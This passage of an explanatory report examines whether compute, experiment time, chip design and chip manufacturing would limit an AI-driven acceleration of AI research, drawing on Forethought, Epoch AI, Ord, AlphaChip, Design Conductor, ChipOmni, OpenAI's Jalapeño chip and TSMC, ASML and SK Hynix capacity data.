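| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Estimates of this elasticity for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible and expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In its calculations, compute would then slow the early stages of an explosion only slightly, but could become a serious limit once research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. With the larger weight for compute, the limit would matter much sooner.

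Forethought expects a higher elasticity for several reasons. Economists usually measure the effect of changing the number of workers per machine about twofold, which is a poor guide to what millions of extra researchers could do. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. A laboratory with plenty of labour could also design its experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make its code more efficient.

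These arguments are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for or against them from AI research. The survey collected guesses, and nobody has yet observed a laboratory reorganised around millions of researchers. Today's agents also rely heavily on experiments, which accounted for most of the spending in METR's NanoGPT runs.

A stronger argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments can then grow as fast as the automated workforce, which removes the reason to cut r to a third. But this doesn't apply to experiments near the frontier. The same efficiency gain also makes the largest models more capable, so experiments that must match their capability need as much compute as before.

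Forethought argues that researchers don't need experiments near the frontier. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This reply has the most direct historical support, and it casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number of such experiments stayed constant at each company. But if larger training runs caused much of the apparent algorithmic progress, they could have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

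Small experiments can also mislead researchers. In 2020, researchers used small runs to work out how developers should divide extra compute between larger models and more training text. Larger experiments in 2022 showed that models needed much more text than the earlier rule implied. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that correcting this mistake cut the compute needed at 2023 scales by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other innovations may look useless until models are large enough. For instance, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

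Researchers could avoid some of these mistakes by testing an idea at several small scales and extrapolating from how its benefit changes. They would still need some large experiments to find out where the trend breaks.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects strong compute bottlenecks, but his estimate of about a 15 percent chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year still falls within Forethought's range.

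### Why better algorithms may need larger training runs

Even if automated researchers could test every idea, they would still have to train a model that used the results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many of the benefits of better algorithms appear only in large training runs.

In a tiny training run of about 10^16 operations, the improvements in the study reduce the compute needed by only about 20-fold compared with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale the study uses for notable models in 2023, the reduction is about 3,360-fold. Most of this comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which cuts compute 352-fold, and from better balancing model size and training text, which gives the 3.7-fold reduction mentioned above. The improvements that work equally well at any size together reduce it by a factor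 of 2.6.

This makes it easy to mistake growth in compute for new ideas. Suppose a developer discovers nothing new but trains a larger model every year with the same modern design. Measured against an LSTM, the model's efficiency appears to grow exponentially, by 63 percent a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. But it stays exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

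Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean for a software loop with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so C is 5,000. If researchers double A to 100, C doubles to 10,000. If they double A again to 200, C stays at 10,000 because T is now the smaller number. Capability then rises only if training compute does. If T also doubles to 200, C reaches 40,000.

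In the more common model, C = A × T, the second improvement in algorithms would have helped as much as the first. In the extreme model, better algorithms eventually stop producing more capable researchers, so the loop stops speeding up.

T can vary somewhat even with a fixed stock of chips. A company that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could make them up to ten times as large by using all of its research compute for them, or it could train for longer. Either would help for a while, but the company would have to accept fewer experiments or a longer wait for each model.

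The evidence shows that scale matters, but not that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and its results for 2023 require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The paper includes no experiments on better data and doesn't cover training after pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. Without that growth, researchers might concentrate on improvements that work at any size.

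So far, such improvements have been modest, and their gains overlap. Combining the changes that the study tested on small models, including the switch from LSTMs, saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7. Automated researchers could therefore find many small improvements and still gain much less than the individual results suggest. Epoch AI suspects that large gains at a fixed scale are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. But it thinks that better data and practice environments might avoid this limit.

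### How long does each round take?

Automated researchers would have to wait for results even if they had enough chips. By Amdahl's law, if experiments take half of a project's time, even infinitely fast researchers would only halve the total. They could spread each experiment over more chips to finish it sooner, but could then run fewer experiments at once.

The growth equation also doesn't account for the need to run some experiments in order. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which research effort and existing software are complements. At any given level of software, each additional researcher helps less, and the pace of progress has a ceiling that rises only as the software improves. But Ho and Whitfill note that this model's parameters are harder to estimate.

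The longest wait is for a new model to be trained. If every generation of automated researchers required a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year. A developer could use more efficient training to shorten the runs or to train more capable models. If efficiency doubled each time, the developer could train equally capable models in three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, or keep each run at three months and train a more capable model each time.

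A new architecture usually requires training a model from scratch, but many other improvements don't. Epoch AI cites an estimate that individual techniques applied after pretraining usually improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Automated researchers could therefore make several rounds of improvements between large training runs. But Ord expects the fastest of these improvement loops to run out of gains quickly. An agent might redesign its own tools in seconds, but probably couldn't keep improving for long if the underlying model stayed the same.

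Ord models the process as separate rounds instead of continuous growth. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds that each take half as long as the last would meet this condition, but rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit. No gain per round, however large, would change this. A minimum length for each round, which Ord thinks is very likely, would also rule out growth to infinity.

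Progress could still accelerate a lot before the rounds reached their minimum length. Suppose each round makes AI 50 percent more capable, and rounds shrink from a year to three months and can't get any shorter. Growth rises from 1.5-fold to about 5-fold a year and stays there. Ord considers a path like this plausible, with progress eventually slowing as AI approaches some upper limit. But if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, progress could keep accelerating even with three-month rounds. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

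### How to measure the limits directly

Ho and Whitfill think that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of past data. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves a model's software. If teams with little compute did almost as well as the others, experimental compute would be a weak bottleneck. Researchers could also test algorithms at many sizes to see how often those that do best in small runs also do best in large ones. Ho and Whitfill, like Millidge, also want tests of how much progress comes from data. But only a few companies can afford to check whether these results hold at the largest scale.

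Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to vary both labour and compute. Using AI agents instead of people would make this cheaper and show more directly what automated researchers can do with limited compute. It would cost even less to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected doubling both to double progress but doubling researchers alone to add only 10 percent, that would suggest a strong compute bottleneck.

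## Which steps of chip design still need people?

Better chips would give automated researchers more compute for their experiments, but an advanced chip typically costs more than $400 million to bring to market and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor*, 2026). AI agents can now take a small processor from a written description to a finished layout in hours. For the large chips that run AI, though, people still choose the architecture, decide what the tests must cover and approve the design before it goes to the factory.

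### From specification to first samples

A design starts with a specification, which sets out what the chip must compute, how fast and with how much power. Architects decide how to achieve this, for example how many arithmetic units to include and how much memory to put next to them. Engineers then write code, usually in Verilog, that describes what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock.

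Verification overlaps with writing the chip's code. Engineers run the code in simulators, compare the results with the specification, and use mathematical tools to prove that certain errors can't occur. To produce the physical layout, software turns the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and connects them. If a signal would arrive too late, engineers adjust the layout or rewrite the code.

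Final checks confirm that the layout matches the code, meets its timing targets and follows the factory's rules. The team then sends the layout file to the factory, a step called tape-out. Months later the factory returns the first samples, and engineers test them with real software.

Verification takes the most labour. Siemens, which sells chip design software, found that in 2020 there was about one verification engineer for every design engineer, and that design engineers spent 47 percent of their time on verification (Siemens, 2021). If verification engineers do nothing else, verification takes up almost three quarters of the two groups' combined time. Some processor projects have five verification engineers per designer, which would raise the share to about 91 percent. These shares exclude layout and other work. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by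 Siemens and Wilson Research Group, found that verification takes roughly half of project time.

Most chips need much smaller teams than a leading processor does. In an older survey that SemiWiki describes, the average project had about 12 designers and 12 verification engineers at its peak.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

Conventional software has long placed the millions of small gates on a chip, but engineers often positioned the largest blocks, such as memories, by hand. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place these blocks. It divides the chip's area into a grid and places one block at a time, as *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes. After the last block, other software positions the small gates, and a program scores the result by estimating how long and how crowded the wires will be. Training then makes high-scoring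 placements more likely.

AlphaChip gets only one score for a long series of decisions, so it needs many attempts to learn. Google therefore trained it on earlier chip blocks so that it could start each new block with some experience. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2021 and claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

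Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had been used in the previous three generations of TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Google runs these chips in its data centres, so AlphaChip has had far more practical use than most AI design systems. But it only arranged blocks that people had designed.

In 2023, researchers at the University of California San Diego tested the code Google had released and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, often produced better layouts. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, which sells such software, drew on their study and an unpublished one to argue that AlphaChip was also worse than human designers. He criticised the *Nature* paper for leaving out data and steps needed to reproduce its results.

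AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not run the method as published. They said the group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. They also objected that the test designs didn't represent modern chips.

The San Diego group then expanded its 2023 study into *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed journal paper that responds to these objections. For some of the new tests, the group started from a pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. This addresses the complaint about skipped training, though the public version may differ from the one Google uses internally.

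AlphaChip is probably useful to Google, which would have little reason to keep using a tool that made its chips worse. It is harder to tell how much better AlphaChip is than other software, because outsiders can't run rival tools on Google's TPU designs. Even if Google's claims are right, AlphaChip saves time on only one part of the layout, and others still have to write the specification and the code and do most of the verification.

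### Agents that write and check hardware code

Language models are well suited to hardware code because it is text that a program can test. The three companies that dominate chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all sell agents for this work. Cadence says its agents cut a five-week round of checking to less than a day, a more than 40-fold gain. Synopsys claims only a 2-fold gain in most cases, and up to 5-fold in some, for the whole path from specification to verified code, which takes a team four to six months. Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer, reports a productivity gain of 10 to 30 percent in writing code.

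Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* points out that all of these figures come from the sellers or their customers. The figures also measure different things. The largest gains are for single rounds of checking, so they are weak evidence of how much sooner a whole chip would be ready.

Agents have helped less with physical layout. A run of the layout software can take hours or days, and sometimes weeks, so each change takes a long time to test. The results are also harder to judge, because a layout that saves power may be slower or take up more space.

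AI use is already widespread but mostly limited to particular tasks. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of the 604 people in the 2026 survey used AI for verification beyond trials, but only 9 percent had integrated it broadly. The survey also counted older machine learning methods as AI. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes a platform of seven specialised agents with which Synopsys wants to connect more of the steps. Synopsys plans to make it generally available by the end of 2026, but still expects people to make the important approval decisions.

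### From a written specification to a layout

Several groups have tried to automate the whole design process. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025) describes agents that designed two simple processors, with engineers guiding them mainly during debugging and the conversion of code into gates. Three months later, Krishna and colleagues gave their agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word specification and some standard tools. In 12 hours it produced several layouts for a simple processor without further help.

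Krishna and colleagues work for Verkor, the start-up that develops Design Conductor. They compare the processor's performance to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron laptop chip. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody has manufactured the processor. Its layout follows an academic model of a 7-nanometre process instead of a real factory's rules.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) went further in November with *ChipOmni*. Their agents designed a processor, along with its memory and connections to other devices, from a written specification. Over 16 sessions, the agents fixed 12 problems, including errors in the code and in the layout tools' settings. Conventional software did the detailed wiring and reduced violations of the layout rules from 82,385 to zero in seven rounds. The finished layout passed all the final checks, but the team has not yet had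 the chip made.

The table compares these projects with three that used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA lets a team run a design on real hardware, but it doesn't test the layout a factory would print.

| Project | What people did | Result | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor, March 2026 | Wrote the specification | Simple processor at 1.48 GHz | Simulation |
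| *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), May | Set the task | AI accelerator in about 80 hours | FPGA |
| Architect Labs' Redwood, August 2026 | Two architects wrote the specification | AI accelerator in under two weeks | FPGA |
| *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), October | Set goals, approved work and decided when to stop | Improved processor | FPGA |
| ChipOmni, November 2026 | Wrote the specification | Small processor system at 25 MHz | Simulation and layout checks |

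These designs are tiny compared with a leading AI chip. ChipOmni's layout has 224,181 cells, each a small group of transistors. At ten transistors per cell, that is about 2 million transistors, while Nvidia's Blackwell processor has 208 billion. The difference in difficulty is smaller than the difference in size, because a large AI chip contains many copies of the same circuits. But engineers still have to make all the copies work together without running short of power, memory or cooling.

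Krishna and colleagues report that Design Conductor needs experienced architects to get good results on complex designs, though it had no particular trouble with much larger bodies of code. The models behind it sometimes treated hardware code like ordinary software. In one case, the agent assumed that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit. The design tools exposed the mistake, but correcting it took time.

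### A manufactured example

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, is the clearest case of language models helping to design a large chip that has been manufactured. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. OpenAI says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out and that its models sped up parts of the work.

The nine-month figure for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip counts from the first hardware code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratories, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says the usual time is 18 months to two years. If that includes choosing the architecture, it should be compared with something closer to 16 months,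 and OpenAI saved much less time than the nine-month figure suggests.

AI wasn't the only reason for the speed. OpenAI had a skilled team averaging fewer than 100 people, and Broadcom did most of the physical design. Broadcom also reuses circuits from earlier chips, which Tom's Hardware says helped the project move quickly. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

The evidence for AI's contribution to individual circuits is better. OpenAI reported that AI made the chip's matrix units 10 percent smaller in area than a design that people had optimised. When the first samples arrived in May 2026, its models also improved a piece of test software from 0.31 to 88.94 percent of the chip's theoretical speed in about 40 hours. Ho says AI made OpenAI's engineers more productive without replacing them.

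### Why do people still check the design?

A company can fix most software errors with an update, but a serious circuit error may require a new version of the chip. Each tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and new samples take months to arrive. If they take six months, skipping a month of verification saves time on average only if it adds less than a one-in-six chance of another tape-out, which the company would also have to pay for.

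Custom chips often need extra rounds of design and manufacturing before production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* found that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips said their first samples were good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The survey doesn't establish why, but possible reasons are that chips have become more complex and that companies that used to buy chips now design their own. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that success rates have fallen especially sharply among these newcomers. Wider use of AI has not yet reversed the decline.

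Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a chip can fail even if every block passes its tests, because problems can appear once software, power use and security features interact. Testing all these interactions before the chip is made takes too long. Siemens and Nvidia used special hardware to run a design through trillions of clock cycles in days (Siemens, 2026). A finished 2 GHz chip runs a trillion cycles in about eight minutes.

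More computing power would allow more tests, but someone also has to decide what to test. The specification given to Design Conductor, an AI agent, limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The agent could also check its design against an existing simulator that gave the right answer for every instruction. A company that invents a new kind of AI chip has to build such a reference itself. If one model writes both the design and the tests, it may misread the specification the same way in both.

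AI-written tests are also still unreliable. On 83 real designs, the formal checks that ChipOmni wrote caught 18 percent of deliberately planted faults, compared with 10 percent for the baseline. A company that relied on these checks alone would send most such faults to manufacturing. A full verification process would catch more, because formal checks are only one kind of test and ChipOmni had a single attempt at each design.

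### How much time would instant design save?

Jalapeño gives a rough timeline. If OpenAI started in mid-2024 and took 16 months to reach tape-out, it sent the design to the factory in late 2025. The first samples came back about six months later, in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start using the chip for customers later in 2026, which leaves about six more months for testing and production. The wait for samples may have been shorter, because Ho has described design work in November 2025 as taking place before tape-out.

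On this timeline, a chip takes about 28 months to reach data centres. If AI completed the design in a few days, the chip would arrive in about 12 months. A conventional chip that takes two years to design would also arrive in about 12 months, instead of 36. Making design a hundred times faster would therefore make the whole process only two or three times as fast. If the first samples had a serious error, another round of manufacturing would add about six months, however quickly AI corrected the design.

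The first deliveries would also be a small part of the world's compute. Even if factories made nothing else, a new design would take about 12 months to make up half of all chips, based on the estimate by Davidson and colleagues, or 7 months based on the newer growth figure. An AI company could benefit sooner by using the first new chips for its most important training runs.

Companies already design their next chip while factories make the current one, so faster design wouldn't necessarily let them release chips more often. The main benefit would be that each chip used more recent ideas. If chips improve by 40 percent a year, getting each design 16 months sooner would make the chips available at any time about 57 percent better. This would be a one-time gain unless AI also made chips improve faster. Engineers would still have to wait about six months for the factory to make samples before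 they could find out how a new design behaved.

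## Which steps of chip manufacturing still need people?

OpenAI waited about six months for the first samples of its Jalapeño chip, and machines did most of the work during that time. In a modern chip factory, machines carry the wafers, process them and measure the results. People still repair the machines, work out why chips fail and install new equipment. Automating these jobs could raise the output of existing factories, but a large increase would require new factories, which also need scarce machines and take years to build.

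### How does a wafer become an AI accelerator?

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. In *deposition*, a machine covers it with a very thin film, for example of metal. In *lithography*, another machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. *Etching* then removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it uncovered. The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, with cleaning, polishing and measuring in between. An advanced wafer commonly takes three months or more to finish.

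A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI processors, and a tiny particle can ruin any of them. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If defects land at random, the yield is roughly

e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. For a chip of 8 square centimetres and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45 percent, or 27 good chips per wafer. Halving the number of defects raises it to 67 percent, or 40 chips. For a chip of only 1 square centimetre, the same improvement raises the yield from 90 to 95 percent. Real yields for large chips can be better than this, because designers include spare circuits that take over from faulty ones.

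Meanwhile, memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that a processor can read data faster. Advanced packaging then joins processors and HBM stacks. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. Factories test the parts before joining them because one bad part can waste all the others. If a package has two processors and eight memory stacks, and each has a 99 percent chance of working, about one package in ten still fails.

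### The work people do in a running factory

TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that its manufacturing is highly automated. A transport system carries wafers between machines, and AI scheduling software decides which wafers each machine should process next. Machine learning helps the company spot defects, detect failing equipment and estimate measurements that would take too long to make on every wafer.

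People are most useful when something unexpected happens. If the yield drops, engineers might compare which machines processed the good and bad wafers to find the one responsible. Technicians then open it, replace a worn part and run test wafers before production resumes. Equipment makers do some of this work too. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold, about 28 percent of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

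TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025. About half were professionals, a group that includes engineers, and 24,917 were technicians. The company's four largest factory sites can process more than 13 million wafers a year. At the same ratio of employees to wafers, a factory that processes 30,000 wafers a month would have about 2,500 staff, including 700 technicians and 1,200 professionals. This estimate is rough because TSMC's total includes researchers, office staff and people at smaller sites, and because the most advanced wafers take more work than older ones.

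The number of technicians grew by only 2 percent in 2025, while the number of professionals grew by 10 percent and revenue by 32 percent. Part of the rise in revenue came from selling more expensive chips, but a factory evidently doesn't need many more technicians to produce much more value.

Replacing all these people with robots wouldn't make the machines process wafers any faster. Factories already run day and night, so the gains would have to come from fewer stoppages and better yields. ASML says its newest type of EUV machine, High-NA, is available close to 90 percent of the time. Raising this to 95 percent would let it process about 6 percent more wafers. In a factory where 80 percent of chips already work, better yields could produce at most 25 percent more working chips.

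Factories can also make more chips in their existing space by using better equipment. ASML's next standard EUV machine, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. If each wafer has to pass through the machine 20 times, one machine running without a break could help finish about 1,000 more wafers a month, provided the rest of the factory can process them.

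techsoda (2026), in *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, reports that TSMC is also converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to its newer 3-nanometre process. This produces more of the chips that AI companies want, but fewer of the older ones.

### How long does a new factory take?

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that building a factory takes two to three years and bringing it up to full production takes another one to two, with "no shortcuts" (quoted in SemiWiki's account of an earnings call). The whole process therefore takes at least three years.

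Individual projects vary more. TSMC's Arizona site began commercial production in late 2024, according to Focus Taiwan, and NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* reports TSMC's latest plans for Taiwan. The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) covers a new Indiana plant for SK Hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, and Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) covers one in South Korea. All the completion dates in the table except the first are plans.

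| Plant | Starting point | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Arizona factory | Construction begins, 2021 | Commercial production, late 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| TSMC's additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan | Announcement, October 2026 | Volume production, first half of 2028 | 15 to 20 months |
| SK Hynix's HBM packaging plant in Indiana | Groundbreaking, August 2026 | Volume production, third quarter of 2029 | About 3 years |
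| SK Hynix's HBM packaging plant in Cheongju, South Korea | Construction begins, April 2026 | Building complete, end of 2027 | About 20 months |

The Asian projects look much faster, but the dates aren't fully comparable. TSMC may have prepared the Tainan site before announcing the factory, and the Cheongju plant will need time to reach full production after the building is complete. The Indiana plant's cleanroom, its dust-free production hall, should open in the second half of 2028, at least 22 months after groundbreaking. Measured from groundbreaking to cleanroom opening, the two SK Hynix plants, in Cheongju and Indiana, may take a similar amount of time.

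It also takes months of work to turn a finished building into a working factory. Workers have to connect each machine to power, gases, chemicals and cooling water, then adjust it until it gives the same results as machines elsewhere. By October 2026, TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona factory and was installing the machines. It expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, nine to eleven months later.

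Skilled labour has been a bottleneck at this stage. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, saying that it couldn't find enough local workers with experience of installing chipmaking equipment. It already employed people with this experience elsewhere, so it sent technicians from Taiwan to help, and production began slightly ahead of the revised date. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, also lists skilled workers among the things the company looks for in a new site, along with land, electricity and water, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026).

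Suppose a factory takes 30 months to build and another 18 to reach full production. If robots and AI-guided workers cut these times to 20 and 6 months, the factory would reach full production in 26 months instead of 48. AI software could still go through many generations in those 26 months. The remaining delay would come from steps such as letting concrete harden, waiting for deliveries and processing the first wafers, which extra workers can't speed up much.

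### Are there enough machines?

Faster construction would help only if the new factories could get equipment. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and cost around $200 million each. It shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for 2026 at about 65 and plans to add 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028. Both increases together would raise capacity to about 110 machines a year, two and a half times the number shipped in 2025.

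In October 2026, ASML acknowledged that its planned output won't meet demand in 2027 or 2028. The company may be able to add about a dozen machines to the 2028 total (Khaleej Times, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026). It is also building a second campus, but the first part won't open until 2029. Customers already wait more than a year between order and delivery (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, 2026).

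For a chip factory, this bottleneck is machinery, but for ASML it is partly the time and labour needed to assemble each machine. Automation could reduce both, and ASML is already trying to shorten the time each machine spends in its cleanrooms. If it succeeded, its suppliers would have to produce parts faster too. ASML says its suppliers, including Zeiss, the German firm that makes its optical systems, are not limiting it now. They could become the next bottleneck if ASML expanded faster than planned.

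TSMC said in July that it did not expect a lack of equipment to limit its expansion. Both companies could be right, since ASML's largest customers may have secured their machines early and left newer or smaller buyers to wait. TSMC also made its statement three months before ASML admitted that it would fall short.

Equipment makers also have a financial reason to expand cautiously. If ASML builds factories for a boom that ends, it will be left with space it can't use. It now demands down payments large enough to hurt customers who cancel, and it is holding off on accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. TSMC has sent teams to the United States to check whether cloud companies' data centres will have the buildings and power for the chips they want. Automation can make expansion cheaper, but demand for the chips may still fall before a new factory opens.

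### Memory and packaging

An AI accelerator also needs HBM, and only three companies make it in large quantities. SK Hynix had 58 percent of the market by revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21 percent each. On August 27, 2026, Kwak said that SK Hynix expected the general shortage of memory chips to last through the end of 2030. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company repeated the warning in October, by which time it had committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production to long-term contracts.

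The main constraint is factory capacity. In March, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20 percent below demand and that adding more would take at least four to five years. Memory makers also compete with firms such as TSMC for ASML's machines. In the third quarter of 2026, memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales.

SK Hynix benefits when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because they are then more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. Its third-quarter operating profit was almost 80 percent of its revenue. In July, Kwak expected demand to exceed supply beyond 2030, but in August he predicted a better balance after that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. UBS has forecast a shortage until at least the second quarter of 2028.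 All these forecasts depend on AI companies continuing to spend, and investors are worried enough about this that SK Hynix's shares have lost just over half their value since their mid-year peak.

When memory is in short supply, AI companies can still get more of it by outbidding other buyers. Memory makers have switched production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, which has pushed up the prices of phones and computers. The research firm Gartner expected smartphone shipments to fall by 8.4 percent in 2026 and PC shipments by 10.4 percent. AI hardware can therefore grow faster than total chip production for a while, but this gets harder as AI takes a larger share.

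Packaging is another bottleneck. Wei said in October that TSMC couldn't meet demand for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, despite large increases in capacity every year. Here too, the company needs more factories and machines, as well as people to install the machines.

By contrast, basic materials weren't scarce in 2025. TSMC reported that supply matched demand for blank wafers, chemicals, gases and the materials it uses in lithography and polishing. Since the same industry makes blank wafers for TSMC and for memory makers, the wafer shortage in memory is probably a shortage of factories to process wafers. Materials could still run short later. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth components, in case Chinese export restrictions disrupt supplies.

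### Testing new processes on real wafers

A new manufacturing process lets factories make smaller, faster or more efficient transistors. TSMC spent NT$246 billion (about $8 billion) on research and development in 2025, or 6.5 percent of its revenue. Its central research teams develop new processes, while teams at the factories improve existing ones. A new process takes years to reach customers. TSMC was developing its A14 process in 2025 but doesn't plan volume production until 2028. Some of its research is for technology eight to ten years away.

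Simulations can rule out many bad ideas, but they can't predict every interaction between hundreds of machines and materials, so engineers try changes on real wafers. They might etch five wafers in a batch of 25 for slightly longer than the rest, then compare the finished circuits. To save time, they often run only the few steps they want to study. But finding a fault that appears only when all the layers are in place requires a full run, which takes months.

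ASML's High-NA machines give an idea of how much physical work this involves. They print finer patterns than standard EUV machines, but factories have to learn how to use them. By October 2025, customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on them, according to ASML (2025). A year later, Intel alone had run more than a million, though some were for products rather than experiments. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel now uses High-NA for certain layers of a laptop processor. Intel qualified both types of machine for the same layers and got matching yields.

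AI could help engineers choose which changes to test, notice patterns in measurements and find the causes of defects. TSMC already uses generative AI to detect variations in its processes and speed up engineering analysis, though it describes the benefits only in general terms.

How much time AI saves by automating analysis and planning depends on whether it also reduces the number of experiments. Suppose developing a new process takes ten rounds of trials, each with 80 days in the factory and 20 days of analysis and planning, for a total of 1,000 days. If AI did the analysis and planning instantly, the work would still take 800 days, all of them in the factory. If AI also chose experiments so well that five rounds were enough, it would take 400.

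A better manufacturing process can also increase the number of chips a factory makes. Davidson and colleagues point out that automated hardware research might achieve this in existing factories. Such improvements could spread without the wait for new buildings, but factories may have to stop some production to install them.

### Can AI replace experience?

One argument for slow progress is that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in the heads of its staff. Davidson and colleagues expect chip research to resist automation longer than software research because experts pass on their knowledge through apprenticeships, mostly at companies that don't develop AI. This makes training data hard to collect. They expect chip production to take longer still because it involves many kinds of physical work.

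TSMC also emphasises experience in its training, with a guideline that 70 percent of learning should come from doing the job, 20 percent from feedback and guidance, and 10 percent from formal teaching. Its average employee has been there for almost nine years. With experience, a technician may recognise a failing pump by its sound without being able to write down how it differs from the sound of a working one.

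But a lot of TSMC's knowledge is already written down. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025. The company is also turning its manufacturing experience into standard software procedures. An AI system with access to these records and to data from the machines could give new technicians the advice they now get from experienced colleagues. TSMC would be reluctant to share its secrets with an AI company, so it would probably want to run the system itself.

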